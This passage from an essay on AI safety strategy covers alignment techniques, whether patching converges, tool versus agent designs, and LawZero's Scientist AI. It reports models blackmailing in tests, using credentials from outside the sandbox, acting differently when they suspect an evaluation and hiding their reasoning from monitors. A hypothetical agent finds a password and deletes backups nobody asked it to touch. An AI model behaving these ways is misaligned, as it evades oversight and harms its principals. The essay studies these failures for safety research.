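- In AI feedback, another model does the rating according to written principles.
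- In weak-to-strong training, a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, in the hope that it will learn the intention behind the lessons and not the supervisor's mistakes.
- In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge.
- Representation engineering finds the patterns of internal activity that go with something like dishonesty and alters them.

The table summarises their reasoning about these five.

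| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept a high safety cost | holds | holds | holds | unclear | holds |
| Capabilities grow very far or very suddenly | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | holds |
| Models learn early on to fake good behaviour | may fail | may fail | may fail | holds | may fail |
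| AI systems collude with each other | holds | may fail | may fail | may fail | holds |
| Training on a narrow bad task makes a model misbehave widely | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | holds |
| Judging an answer is no easier than producing it | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | holds |
| Lessons from alignment training carry over in dangerous ways | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail | may fail |

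Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit easily into how companies already train models. But they have nearly the same weaknesses, differing only on collusion, so using all three together would leave five of the seven conditions uncovered. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because dangerous generalisation is the only condition that clearly threatens both. However, Dung and Mai know of no demonstration of debate built into a highly capable general system.

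The two remaining techniques have fewer of these weaknesses, but they require giving up much more for safety. One is a system built to explain and predict without pursuing goals, which would be a limit by design. Defence in depth can therefore support adding a limit to a set of patches, if the limit fails under different conditions than the patches do.

This analysis is theoretical, and Dung and Mai call it exploratory. They reasoned about each cell of the table without measuring anything, so "may fail" could mean a 2% chance or a 60% chance. They also left out monitoring and testing, which are a large part of what companies add to training. A monitor might well catch a model whose training had failed, but it might also share that model's weaknesses, since developers commonly use one advanced AI system to monitor another.

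### Whether fixes add up

The case for limits depended heavily on N, the number of failure modes that patching leaves undiscovered. Whether patching gets anywhere depends on what happens to N over time. Suppose that in each round developers find a fraction d of the undiscovered failure modes, and that each fix removes m of them on average, counting the one it was meant for. Meanwhile new abilities and new uses add g more. Then

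N(next) = N − m · d · N + g,

and, as long as m · d is no more than 1, N settles at g / (m · d).

With invented values of g = 10 and d = 25%, patching settles at 40 undiscovered failure modes if each fix removes only its own target, and at 20 if each fix removes two. In the earlier example, a limit that fails 10% of the time was better than patching once there were 12 or more undiscovered failure modes. To keep the number below 12, each fix would have to remove about 3.4. If a fix creates a new flaw, as the corrections to Multics did, m, the net number removed per fix, can drop to zero. N, the number of undiscovered failure modes, never reaches zero while new ones are being added, so patching "converges" only in the sense that N settles at a tolerably low level.

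Kutasov and colleagues tried several fixes for one failure and then looked at what else had changed. They began with the obvious fix, training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI faced a dilemma much like those in the tests and did not take the harmful option. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) only from 22% to 15%. When the AI in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much of this data it fell to about 1%.

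However, training on cases like the tests did not reduce misbehaviour on a separate set of automated audits. In the formula, m was close to 1. A test also becomes much less useful once a model has trained on near copies of it, so developers would see a reassuring score from a model that was hardly any safer in general.

A much less direct fix worked better. The researchers trained the model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. The AI never had to act, so the training looked quite different from the tests. This training achieved the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the data, and the resulting model did best on the broader audit. The quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its "constitution" (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave),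 the rate of misbehaviour went back up to 19%.

In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not written around the test scenarios. The benefits lasted through later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on which documents about their intended behaviour they were trained on beforehand. Both results suggest that some fixes change something that affects a model's behaviour in many situations, as a high m would require.

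Results from released models also support this approach, with some qualifications. According to Anthropic's summary of *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test, which Opus 4 failed up to 96% of the time. The perfect scores of Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 are weaker evidence than the later ones, because both models had trained on scenarios like the test. In situations unlike its training scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved far more often than Opus 4.5.

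*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports a second comparison, from tests in which Anthropic deliberately weakened the sandbox around each model. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. That is a large fall for a general and increasingly capable model. But Opus 5.5 had already reached 3.3%, so Mythos 5.2 brought almost no further improvement. The remaining 3% could also matter a good deal in a system that runs millions of sessions, though sandboxes are usually harder to escape in ordinary sessions.

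Fixing failures is also getting faster. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents work on ten known failures, including deception, flattery and compliance with harmful requests. The agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them. Their best methods reduced all ten failures, and the improvements carried over to a held-out benchmark, to long audit conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also did better than those from 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. All ten failures already had public benchmarks, though, so the agents sped up the correction only of failures that people had already found and learned to measure.

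### Evidence that they do not

In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside the company's models, gave a less encouraging account. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is hard to reconcile with Kutasov and colleagues' report, from the same company seven months earlier, that teaching character and principles generalised best. Perhaps m is well above 1 for a few carefully chosen fixes and close to 1 for most others. Kutasov and colleagues themselves noticed that a trained model gave different answers about what "Claude" believes and what it believes itself, which suggests that it had not fully absorbed what it was taught.

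A failure can also persist after developers find and describe it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces that year's incidents on real computer systems partly to two tendencies, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. The company had described both in earlier system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model. The formula above assumes that developers fix every failure mode they find, which was too optimistic here.

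Attackers make a failure more likely because they can keep trying. If a stack of safeguards misses 0.1% of attempts, someone who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through, and someone who learns from each attempt should do better. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a public competition in which entrants found more than 60,000 successful attacks on AI agents from leading developers. Many of these presumably exploited the same few weaknesses, so the total is a poor guide to N, but it does suggest that a determined crowd could find plenty of attacks that got past the safeguards of the time.

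Models increasingly notice when someone is testing them, which creates a separate problem for the testing step. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a version of Mythos 5.2 before its release. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves differently when it suspects a test, a good result may show only how it behaves in tests.

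A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought, however. In Anthropic's audits of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with access to the model's internal activity found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The forum user cheema (2026) relays these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, and fairly complains that Anthropic gave little indication of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

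A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might behave worse because it decides that nothing it does is real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. They recommend counting bad behaviour in tests as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation. Good behaviour is harder to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being evaluated. The same doubt applies to the improvement in the weakened sandbox.

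Finding failures in real use may also be getting harder. Developers often monitor a model by reading its written reasoning, and Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. These changes would lower d, the share of failures that developers find in each round. They would also weaken monitors, audits and investigations after an incident, which all depend partly on written reasoning. Tools that read a model's internal activity might make up for some of the loss, and Anthropic's interpretability team has moved much of its effort towards them.

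Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current language models seem to him pretty well aligned, but that he remains very worried about future ones. Kutasov and colleagues consider Opus 4.5 far safer than its predecessors, but say their audits cannot rule out situations in which it would choose to take catastrophic action.

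### What convergence would look like

Scores on known tests can't show whether patching is converging, because they can improve while N stays the same. A better measure would be the number of new kinds of failure that developers find in real use with a fixed amount of searching, weighted by severity and compared across successive models. Anthropic's scan of 481 million transcripts shows that a company can search on the necessary scale. However, most of those transcripts seem to have come from testing and training, so a search of real use would need different records.

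The count would need one correction, since it could fall either because fewer failures are left or because newer models are harder to monitor and the search misses more. To tell which is happening, an auditor could train known flaws into copies of each model and check what share the searchers find without being told what the flaws are. This would give a rough estimate of d, though the flaws people think to plant may be easier to find than those that arise by themselves.

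Patching would be converging if each new model had fewer new, serious kinds of failure than the last, while models took on longer and harder tasks and the search for failures kept finding the same share of planted flaws. It would not be converging if the count of new kinds stayed level or rose, if patched failures returned in new settings, or if the count fell only as fast as the share of planted flaws the search found.

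## Narrow systems and tools in place of general agents

Patching is hardest when a system can attempt any task and act by itself, because every new task and action brings new ways to fail. Some researchers therefore propose not building such systems. AlphaFold and self-driving cars show that AI can be useful without being both general and able to act. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and a biologist decides what to do with the predictions. A self-driving car steers and brakes without human approval, but it can only drive.

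### Tool AI

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Holden Karnofsky (2012) proposed building AI that recommends actions but never takes them. He worked at the charity evaluator GiveWell and was assessing the Singularity Institute, which wanted to build a superintelligent agent whose goals would match what humans want. Karnofsky thought the chance of a disastrous outcome would exceed 90% even if 100 of the best-qualified people had checked the agent's design.

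His model for a safer system was Google Maps. It scores possible routes on factors such as distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. Maps isn't built to make the user arrive anywhere, so deceiving the user would serve no purpose.

In Karnofsky's account, a tool and an agent begin with the same calculation:

A* = the action A that maximises P(A, D),

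where P is the quantity to maximise and D is the available data. An agent then carries out A*. A tool displays A*, along with its likely consequences and the other options that scored well. D stays fixed, so if more data would help, the tool recommends collecting it. Karnofsky would also allow a fixed list of safe ways to fetch data, and would let the tool collect more by itself as trials in each domain showed that this worked.

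Building an AI system as a tool limits its affordances. The system still does the same calculations but doesn't act on the results, so it could still be superhuman in every domain at once.

The design depends on programmers being able to separate the calculation from the action. They can do this with Maps, and Karnofsky guessed, without much confidence, that they could do it with intelligence in general. The separation is less clear with language models, because the same output text is a suggestion if a person reads it and an action if a program runs it.

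### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Eric Drexler proposed limiting each system's task instead. He pictured advanced AI as a large collection of services, each doing a bounded job with limited time and resources. His main example was translation, where a service takes in text, returns a translation, and is then finished. A very good translator might need deep knowledge of history and chemistry, but it would not need plans for the world's future. General ability would come from the whole collection, which would include services that develop new services.

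Developers could keep each service bounded without understanding its inner workings by restricting the information it receives, the size of the model and what it remembers between tasks. They could also train it on a narrow range of material and penalise wasted computation. Drexler expected the pressure against waste to grow as AI improved, so that well-optimised components would have "no spare time to daydream about world domination". But dangerous behaviour is not always wasteful, since getting around a security control may be the most efficient way for a component to finish its task.

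Comprehensive AI Services can include agents, as long as their tasks are stable and bounded. Drexler used self-driving cars to show how such agents could learn. The cars send their experience to the developer, which trains a new version centrally, tests it and installs it in every car. With N cars, experience accumulates N times as fast as with one, and the training cost is divided among all N. The system that improves the cars is separate from the cars themselves, so a car does not rewrite itself as it drives.

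Drexler also considered the worry that a superintelligent agent told to cure cancer might kidnap people to experiment on. He saw no reason to give one system the whole task. Separate services could model cells, plan experiments and compare research proposals, while regulators, doctors and patients kept their present roles.

As Drexler forecast, developers generally train their leading models centrally and release fixed versions, which do not retrain themselves as people use them. But he expected broad ability to come from combining narrower systems, and found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge. A single language model now translates, writes code and answers questions about chemistry. Two services that look separate to their users may run on the same model, and restricting each service does little to limit what that model can do.

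### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Anthony Aguirre (2025), in *Keep the Future Human*, would allow most kinds of AI and prohibit one combination. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) by three properties: autonomy, or independence of action; generality, or breadth of scope; and intelligence, or competence at cognitive tasks. Humans have all three, and Aguirre argues that a system that matched or exceeded the best humans on all of them could replace people and escape their control. If A, G and I are scores for the three properties on a common scale, and t is the level of top human performance, the forbidden region is

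min(A, G, I) ≥ t.

Nobody has such a scale, but the formula shows that the rule lets a system score as high as its developer likes on two properties if it scores low enough on the third.

The table applies this scheme to several systems. The first three are Aguirre's own examples. "High" means high for current AI, which may be well below t.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
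| Auction-bidding bot | high | low | low |
| Small language model | low | high | low |
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | low | low | high |
| AlphaFold | low | low | high |
| Self-driving car | high | low | high |
| Leading language model that only answers questions | low | high | high |
| The same model run as an agent | high | high | high |

Aguirre considers systems that rate high on one property the least problematic, and thinks those that rate high on two need major efforts to manage. The last two rows are awkward for his proposal because the same model appears in both. Its developer or user can move it from one to the other by connecting it to tools and letting it run.

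Much of the limit would therefore have to come from law. Aguirre proposes caps on the computing power that developers use to train and run AI. He also proposes strict liability for harm from systems that combine all three properties, with legal protection for more limited ones. In the chapter *Engineering the future*, he adds that any autonomous system should come with a guarantee, meaning a probability of failure and a reason to believe that figure, ideally a formal proof.

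Aguirre's rule would still permit passive systems that answer questions, superhuman systems in narrow fields, and general systems at human level. He argues that medicine's existing biologists and chemists could achieve a great deal with better tools. He concedes that cures would take longer and calls this "a real cost", but thinks humanity can wait because it could build AGI later, once it knew how to do so safely. This argument is less persuasive for people who would die of a disease in the meantime.

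Aguirre accepts that tools can do harm. He compares them to a chainsaw rather than a pet tiger, and expects them to displace many workers and make scams and manipulation more effective. His answer to whether people can manage these risks is a "clear...maybe".

### Humanist superintelligence

Microsoft adopted a similar position as company policy in November 2025. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) reported that the company was setting up a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, its head of AI, after renegotiating its deal with OpenAI. In *MAI's Superintelligence Team is built to pursue a bold new vision* (2025), Suleyman described the team's aim as advanced AI that stays controllable, aligned and in the service of people.

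Those words describe how a system should behave, and a general model with enough patches might fit them too. Two other commitments, on breadth and autonomy, are closer to limits by design. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) calls for "domain-specific superintelligence" in place of a system that can endlessly improve itself for whatever purpose it arrives at. According to Roth (2025), in *Microsoft AI says it'll make superintelligent AI that won't be terrible*, he also ruled out an "unbounded and unlimited entity with high degrees of autonomy". Both commitments would still allow superhuman skill within a domain.

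Microsoft also accepted that its systems might be less capable as a result. Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, reported that the company would put human control ahead of maximum capability. Suleyman told him that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission".

Microsoft's leaders have continued to stress human control of AI. In September 2026 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that superintelligence must remain under human control and called for broader access to the technology (Compton, 2026, *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*). The same month, Suleyman argued that the way Anthropic trains Claude could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, 2026, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*). In December he predicted that models would exceed human performance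 by 2028 at the latest (Lichtenberg, 2026, *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'*).

These statements show that Microsoft still cares about control, or wants people to think so, but they are weak evidence that it is limiting its systems' breadth or autonomy. Microsoft also sells Copilot, a general assistant that businesses can use to build agents, so the commitment to domain-specific systems doesn't cover all its products. Better evidence would be a decision by Microsoft to leave out a valuable general ability that it knew how to build.

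### Whether advice is safe

In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2012) answered Karnofsky on behalf of the Singularity Institute. He accepted that a tool might be the best design. But he thought a tool would be nearly as hard to build safely as an agent, because both need a model of the world, a way to work out what the user wants and a way to search for plans.

Searching for a plan is a problem because no program can check every possible action. Mathematicians and programmers took about 30 years to show that any Rubik's Cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer and that some positions need all 20. A planner that could outdo people on problems like this would have to invent new methods and write its own code. Its answers would depend on both the goal and which plans those methods happened to find.

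The user also has to understand the answer. If a chess computer recommends moving a pawn, its full reason is a tree of billions of positions. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, nobody may be able to confirm by reasoning that it would work. A designer might score the tool on how well the user understands its explanations, but then the tool is choosing its words for their effect on a person. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the tool replies that death is certain and near. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which gets rid of the disease at no cost.

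Drexler's answer to this kind of worry turns on what exactly the system maximises. Suppose V is the value of the outcome. An adviser could choose the message m that maximises

E[V | the user reads m],

or it could choose the action a that maximises

E[V | someone carries out a]

and then describe that action. Only the first adviser gains by manipulating people.

For example, suppose that treatment X is worth 10, treatment Y is worth 7 and going untreated is worth 0. Given an honest description, half of patients would accept X and all would accept Y. An exaggerated description would persuade 90% to accept X. The first adviser multiplies each treatment's value by the share of patients who would accept it. This gives 5 for describing X honestly, 7 for recommending Y and 9 for exaggerating, so it exaggerates. The second adviser compares only the treatments' values, 10 and 7, so it recommends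 X and wouldn't improve its score by exaggerating.

This seems to meet the objection in principle, though Drexler acknowledged that competition may still favour systems whose messages are perversely appealing. Current chatbots are also closer to the first adviser than he would have liked, since training on human feedback is known to produce flattery. Karnofsky's claim that a tool has no reason to trick anyone is true of Google Maps but may not be true of a model trained to win approval.

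AlphaFold avoids most of these difficulties. Its developers trained it to match protein structures that scientists had already measured, so the training did not reward pleasing the reader. Biologists can also check important predictions in the laboratory. There is no comparable set of correct answers for general advice about business or politics.

### Why agents might win

Even a perfectly safe tool helps little if people abandon it for agents. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that people will switch because agents are better at both acting and learning.

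The argument about acting is that people become the slowest part of the process. If they account for a share h of the time a task takes, and AI makes the rest k times as fast, the whole task speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

However large k becomes, the overall speedup can't exceed 1/h. If a human overseer accounts for half of a trading program's delay, the program can never run more than twice as fast as it does now. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where humans and computers play as teams, the humans at first chose most of the moves. Later they picked among the computer's suggestions, and by about 2007 human mistakes increasingly decided games, including trivial ones such as clicking on the wrong square.

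The formula also suggests that tools might last where the person's effort takes up little of the total time. If a biologist spends an hour studying AlphaFold's prediction before 500 hours of laboratory work, removing that hour would save only 0.2% of the time. Customers want a self-driving car so that they can avoid driving, and the tool version, a navigation app, still leaves them to drive.

Gwern also argues that a system that chooses its own data can learn much faster than one that receives a fixed set. Suppose it has to find the temperature at which a material melts, to within a thousandth of the possible range. It needs on the order of 1,000 samples if their temperatures are random. If it can choose each temperature after seeing the last result, it can halve the remaining range each time and needs only ten samples, since 2^10 = 1,024. AlphaGo reached the level of a professional player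 by predicting the moves in human games, but it became superhuman only by playing against itself.

However, much of this concerns training. AlphaGo played its practice games on a simulated board, and the finished program could still serve as a tool that suggests moves to a human player. The distinction between training and the finished system is central to Drexler's case. He argued that developers can use trial-and-error learning to build a service without making it an open-ended agent.

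He also argued that the need for speed has limits. He accepted that AI would take over fast, "tactical" decisions such as missile guidance and trading, but argued that strategic decisions leave more time. Since a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, leaders could keep their authority and lose little by doing so. This is plausible for a government revising its nuclear strategy over several years. It is less plausible for a company that makes thousands of medium-sized decisions a week, where nobody has time to study the options for each.

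Karnofsky's answer to the problem of competition was that anyone reckless enough to release a powerful agent in a race for power would also ignore theories about making agents safe. He thought the remedy was security measures to stop such people. He may be right, but then tool AI can't protect anyone unless something else restrains the people who prefer agents.

### The spread of agents in 2025 and 2026

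The market has mostly moved from tools to agents, as Gwern expected. ChatGPT, released in 2022, returned text for a person to use, much as Karnofsky had imagined. By early 2025, as Aguirre noted, the leading companies were calling that year the "year of the agent". OpenAI released Operator, which could shop on the web, and programmers began to hand whole tasks to coding agents that edit files and run programs. In 2026 OpenAI tested the long-running model described earlier.

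Tools were easy to turn into agents, as some readers had predicted in 2012. In *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum discussion of Karnofsky's essay, they pointed out that people can use tools to build agents and that demand for agents already existed. Developers now train models to act more like agents. The computer scientist Gaël Varoquaux describes how a model attempts many tasks, trying different sequences of steps and tools, and learns from the sequences that succeed.

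Gwern's claim about learning has held up less well than his claim about acting. Most of what today's agents know still comes from pre-training on a fixed body of text, which is how a tool AI learns. Trial and error then makes them much better at using that knowledge. Agency seems to have added to their intelligence rather than been its main source, though it has become more important.

Drexler's prediction also has a mixed record. He argued that general, self-improving agents would offer "no compelling value" over a collection of services. Companies have found general agents very valuable, though none has released the kind he had in mind, which freely rewrites itself. Many agents also work on bounded tasks. A coding agent that fixes one bug and stops closely resembles one of his services, but its limits come mostly from its instructions and permissions, since the underlying model could attempt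 thousands of other tasks. Drexler never dismissed the danger from agents. In a later post quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents*, he wrote that the importance of such concerns was "assumed, not debated".

This is strong evidence against Karnofsky's expectation that advanced AI would work as a tool by default, but it doesn't show that tools are a bad idea. People still use Google Maps and AlphaFold, and a government could require tools where the market would choose agents.

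### Joining narrow parts together

Aguirre and Drexler both hope to get general ability by combining limited parts. Aguirre describes composite systems in which no single component comes close to AGI and people can monitor how the components work together. The danger is that someone could accidentally build a general agent this way.

Suppose an employee wants to reduce a company's bill for rented servers, and connects three programs:

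- The planner is a language model that reads the goal and a log of what has happened, then writes the next step.
- The coder turns a written step into a program.
- The browser opens web pages, fills in forms and returns the text it finds.

A script of perhaps 20 lines passes messages between them and runs the coder's programs. On each round t, it does the following:

step(t) = planner(goal, log(t))

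result(t) = what the coder's program or the browser returns for step(t)

log(t + 1) = log(t) + step(t) + result(t)

It repeats this until the planner writes "done".

The planner first has the browser open the hosting company's billing page, which requires a password. The planner then has the coder write a program to search the company's files for a password. The script runs the program and finds one, and the browser uses it to log in. The planner finds a large, expensive storage volume that nobody has opened for a year and has the browser delete it. The volume held the company's backups, but the bill falls and the planner writes "done".

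Nobody asked the system to search for passwords or delete backups, and each part did only its own job. The goal was a line of text in the script, and the persistence came from the instruction to repeat. The planner was a tool throughout by Karnofsky's definition, since it only suggested steps and the script carried them out.

A rule that tests each part separately would miss this. With invented scores out of 10 and a threshold of 7, Aguirre's three properties might look like this:

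| Part | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 1 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Coder | 1 | 3 | 8 | 1 |
| Browser | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| All three, joined by the script | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The whole system is above the threshold even though each part is far below it. The employee designed the script to cut one bill, but anyone can use it to book travel or investigate a competitor by changing the line that states the goal.

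Joining parts together doesn't guarantee a competent system. If each step succeeds 95% of the time and one mistake ruins the task, a 20-step task succeeds only 36% of the time. At 99% per step the figure is 82%, and at 99.9% it is 98%. This helps explain why Auto-GPT, a 2023 program that ran a language model in a similar loop, often got stuck, while later agents with much the same design became useful. A combination that is harmless because it keeps failing could become dangerous when someone installs a better planner, even if the script stays the same.

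The example also depends on the planner being general. If it could plan only road routes, no script would make the combination good at cutting bills. A self-driving car combines separate parts for seeing and planning into an agent, but that agent can only steer, brake and accelerate. Drexler's full collection, by contrast, would include a service that matches new tasks to existing services and others that build whatever is missing, and he described the result as a form of general intelligence. He argued that it need not behave like a single agent, but acknowledged that coupled services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour, and called for more research on preventing this.

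*Tools want to become agents* describes another way this can happen. If someone asks a capable tool for the best plan to reach a goal, the tool itself is one of the resources available, and perhaps the most effective one, so the best plan may be to run it as an agent. The person could reject this suggestion, but it might well be good advice by the standard they had set.

Designers can limit how the parts of a system connect as well as the parts themselves. If the script always translates a document, then summarises it, then displays the summary, the planner has nothing to decide. The script could also ask a person to approve each step, which would turn the agent back into a tool but slow it down. If a task has 200 steps that each take the machine five seconds, and a person needs one minute to approve each one, the task takes more than three and a half hours instead of about 17 minutes. Anyone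 who can edit the script can avoid this delay by deleting the line that asks for approval.

A limit on breadth is much harder to remove, since no script could make AlphaFold able to plan. But a general model that can plan can call AlphaFold as easily as it calls a browser, so a narrow tool's safety depends partly on which general models can use it.

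## A predictor built to have no goals

A general model can turn narrow tools into an agent because it can plan towards a goal. Some researchers would keep the general intelligence and leave out the goal. Their idea builds on the "oracle", an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined ways to control one in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous. If an oracle has goals, it can pursue them through its choice of answers.

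Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, wants to build an oracle without goals. LawZero, the nonprofit he founded in Montreal in 2025, calls this system Scientist AI. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) give the fullest account of the design in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They note that earlier work on oracles assumed a superintelligence already existed and tried to contain it, whereas they want to train a system that is very unlikely to develop preferences at all.

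*The Scientist AI*, a shorter overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, treats agency as a combination of affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, each a matter of degree. LawZero would limit the system's affordances and goal-directedness but not its intelligence. The paper defines a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. A chess engine, for example, prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs of cats and dogs has no preference if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it gains one if the developer counts mistakes about cats twice. A language model fresh from pre-training has no goals in this sense either, but developers can easily give it some, for example by training it to produce answers that people like.

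### Separating claims from facts

People write for their own purposes, such as persuading or entertaining someone. A model that learns to imitate their text may also learn to imitate how they pursue those purposes. Claude's blackmail in Anthropic's tests may be an example, since Kutasov and colleagues suspected the model was drawing on science fiction about badly behaved AIs.

LawZero would therefore convert the training data before using it, a step it calls contextualisation. A program would label each item as either a fact or a "communication act". Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven theorems count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a record that someone said something, with the source and the date. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards becomes a record that the society made this claim on its website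 in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false.

The system treats the truth of the claim itself as a hidden variable, which it has to estimate from all the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new drug has a 10% chance of working. Its maker announces that the drug works, but would do so with 90% probability if it worked and 60% if it didn't, so the announcement raises the chance only to 14%. An independent laboratory then reports that the drug works. The laboratory would report this with 80% probability if the drug worked and 5% if it didn't, so the chance rises to 73%.

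Suppose a thousand websites copy the maker's announcement, and would have done so whether or not the drug worked. The chance stays at 73%, because the copies give no evidence about whether the drug works. An ordinary language model would have a thousand more copies of the claim in its training data and could become more likely to repeat it.

### Predicting and explaining

The central part of Scientist AI is a predictor, Q. It takes a statement y and some context x, and returns a probability that the statement is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example in which Q assigns a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

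Q's training target is the Bayesian posterior, which is the probability that someone should assign after taking all the evidence into account:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ).

Here Dₙ is the set of n training records, and P₀ is the prior, the probabilities before any of those records are considered. The prior covers possible causal models of the world and gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions. Training reduces an error, J, that reaches zero only when Q matches Pₙ on every question. Nobody can calculate Pₙ exactly for a problem of this size, so Q can only approximate it, and the approximation improves with more computing power.

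Bengio and colleagues call a predictor of this kind "honest", meaning that its answers depend on the prior, the data and the model, and not on the effects those answers might have. An honest predictor can still be wrong if the data are sparse or misleading.

A second trained component, the explainer, proposes hidden facts that might bear on a question. Q then estimates how likely each one is and how it would change the answer. If z is one of these facts,

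Q(y | x) = Q(z | x) · Q(y | x, z) + Q(not z | x) · Q(y | x, not z).

In practice, the explainer would suggest several sets of facts and the system would average the results. When a record says that someone made a claim, the explainer's suggestions must include whether that claim is true. This forces Q to estimate whether the drug works, not just what the drug's maker would say.

Fornasiere and colleagues argue that the explainer can produce misleading or self-serving arguments without doing much harm, as long as Q evaluates them neutrally. Similarly, a mathematician can check a proof without trusting the person who wrote it.

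### Training without a stake in the outcome

Even an AI that aims only at accuracy could have a reason to influence the world. LawZero compares such an AI to a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and wants to predict the result. He can predict that Brazil will lose, then play badly to make the prediction come true.

Scoring forecasts against what happens can reward this. Suppose that depositors trust an AI's forecast of whether their bank will fail. If it announces a low chance, they stay calm and the bank has a 10% chance of failing. If it announces a high chance, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance becomes 99%. A common way to score forecasts is by their squared error. When the forecast equals the true chance p, the expected penalty is

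p · (1 − p).

That comes to 0.09 for a forecast of 10% and about 0.01 for a forecast of 99%. Training on the results would therefore favour an AI that causes the bank run.

To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues require "consequence invariance", which means that no part of the training may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of the real or predicted effects of its answers. Q trains on a fixed set of records. It may learn to forecast an answer's effects, just as it forecasts anything else, but its score never depends on whether those effects are good. The training data for a later version can include records of what happened after release.

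The rule also applies to developers' choices. They could not release two versions and keep the one that made fewer errors in use. The rule would presumably also stop them from keeping the version customers liked better, which is a normal way to improve a product.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition. Take futures that the prior makes equally likely, given the same past, and swap them throughout. If σ stands for the swap, a consequence-invariant predictor satisfies

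Q(σy | σx) = Q(y | x).

One example is a counter that moves one step left or right at a time. Publishing a forecast that it will move right makes that move more likely, up to a 75% chance. A predictor trying to bring the counter to +10 would push it right from every position below 10. But left and right are mirror images here, so a consequence-invariant predictor that pushes right at +5 must push left at −5, and it cannot push either way at 0. It therefore can't steer the counter to +10, though it could still steer it to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

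The definition protects only against preferences between outcomes that have such a symmetry. An AI system's escape from human control, for example, has no obvious symmetrical counterpart. Bengio and colleagues argue that there are always many symmetries at the level of individual chance events, but they do not analyse how many of these matter for a given outcome, which they call "a critical caveat".

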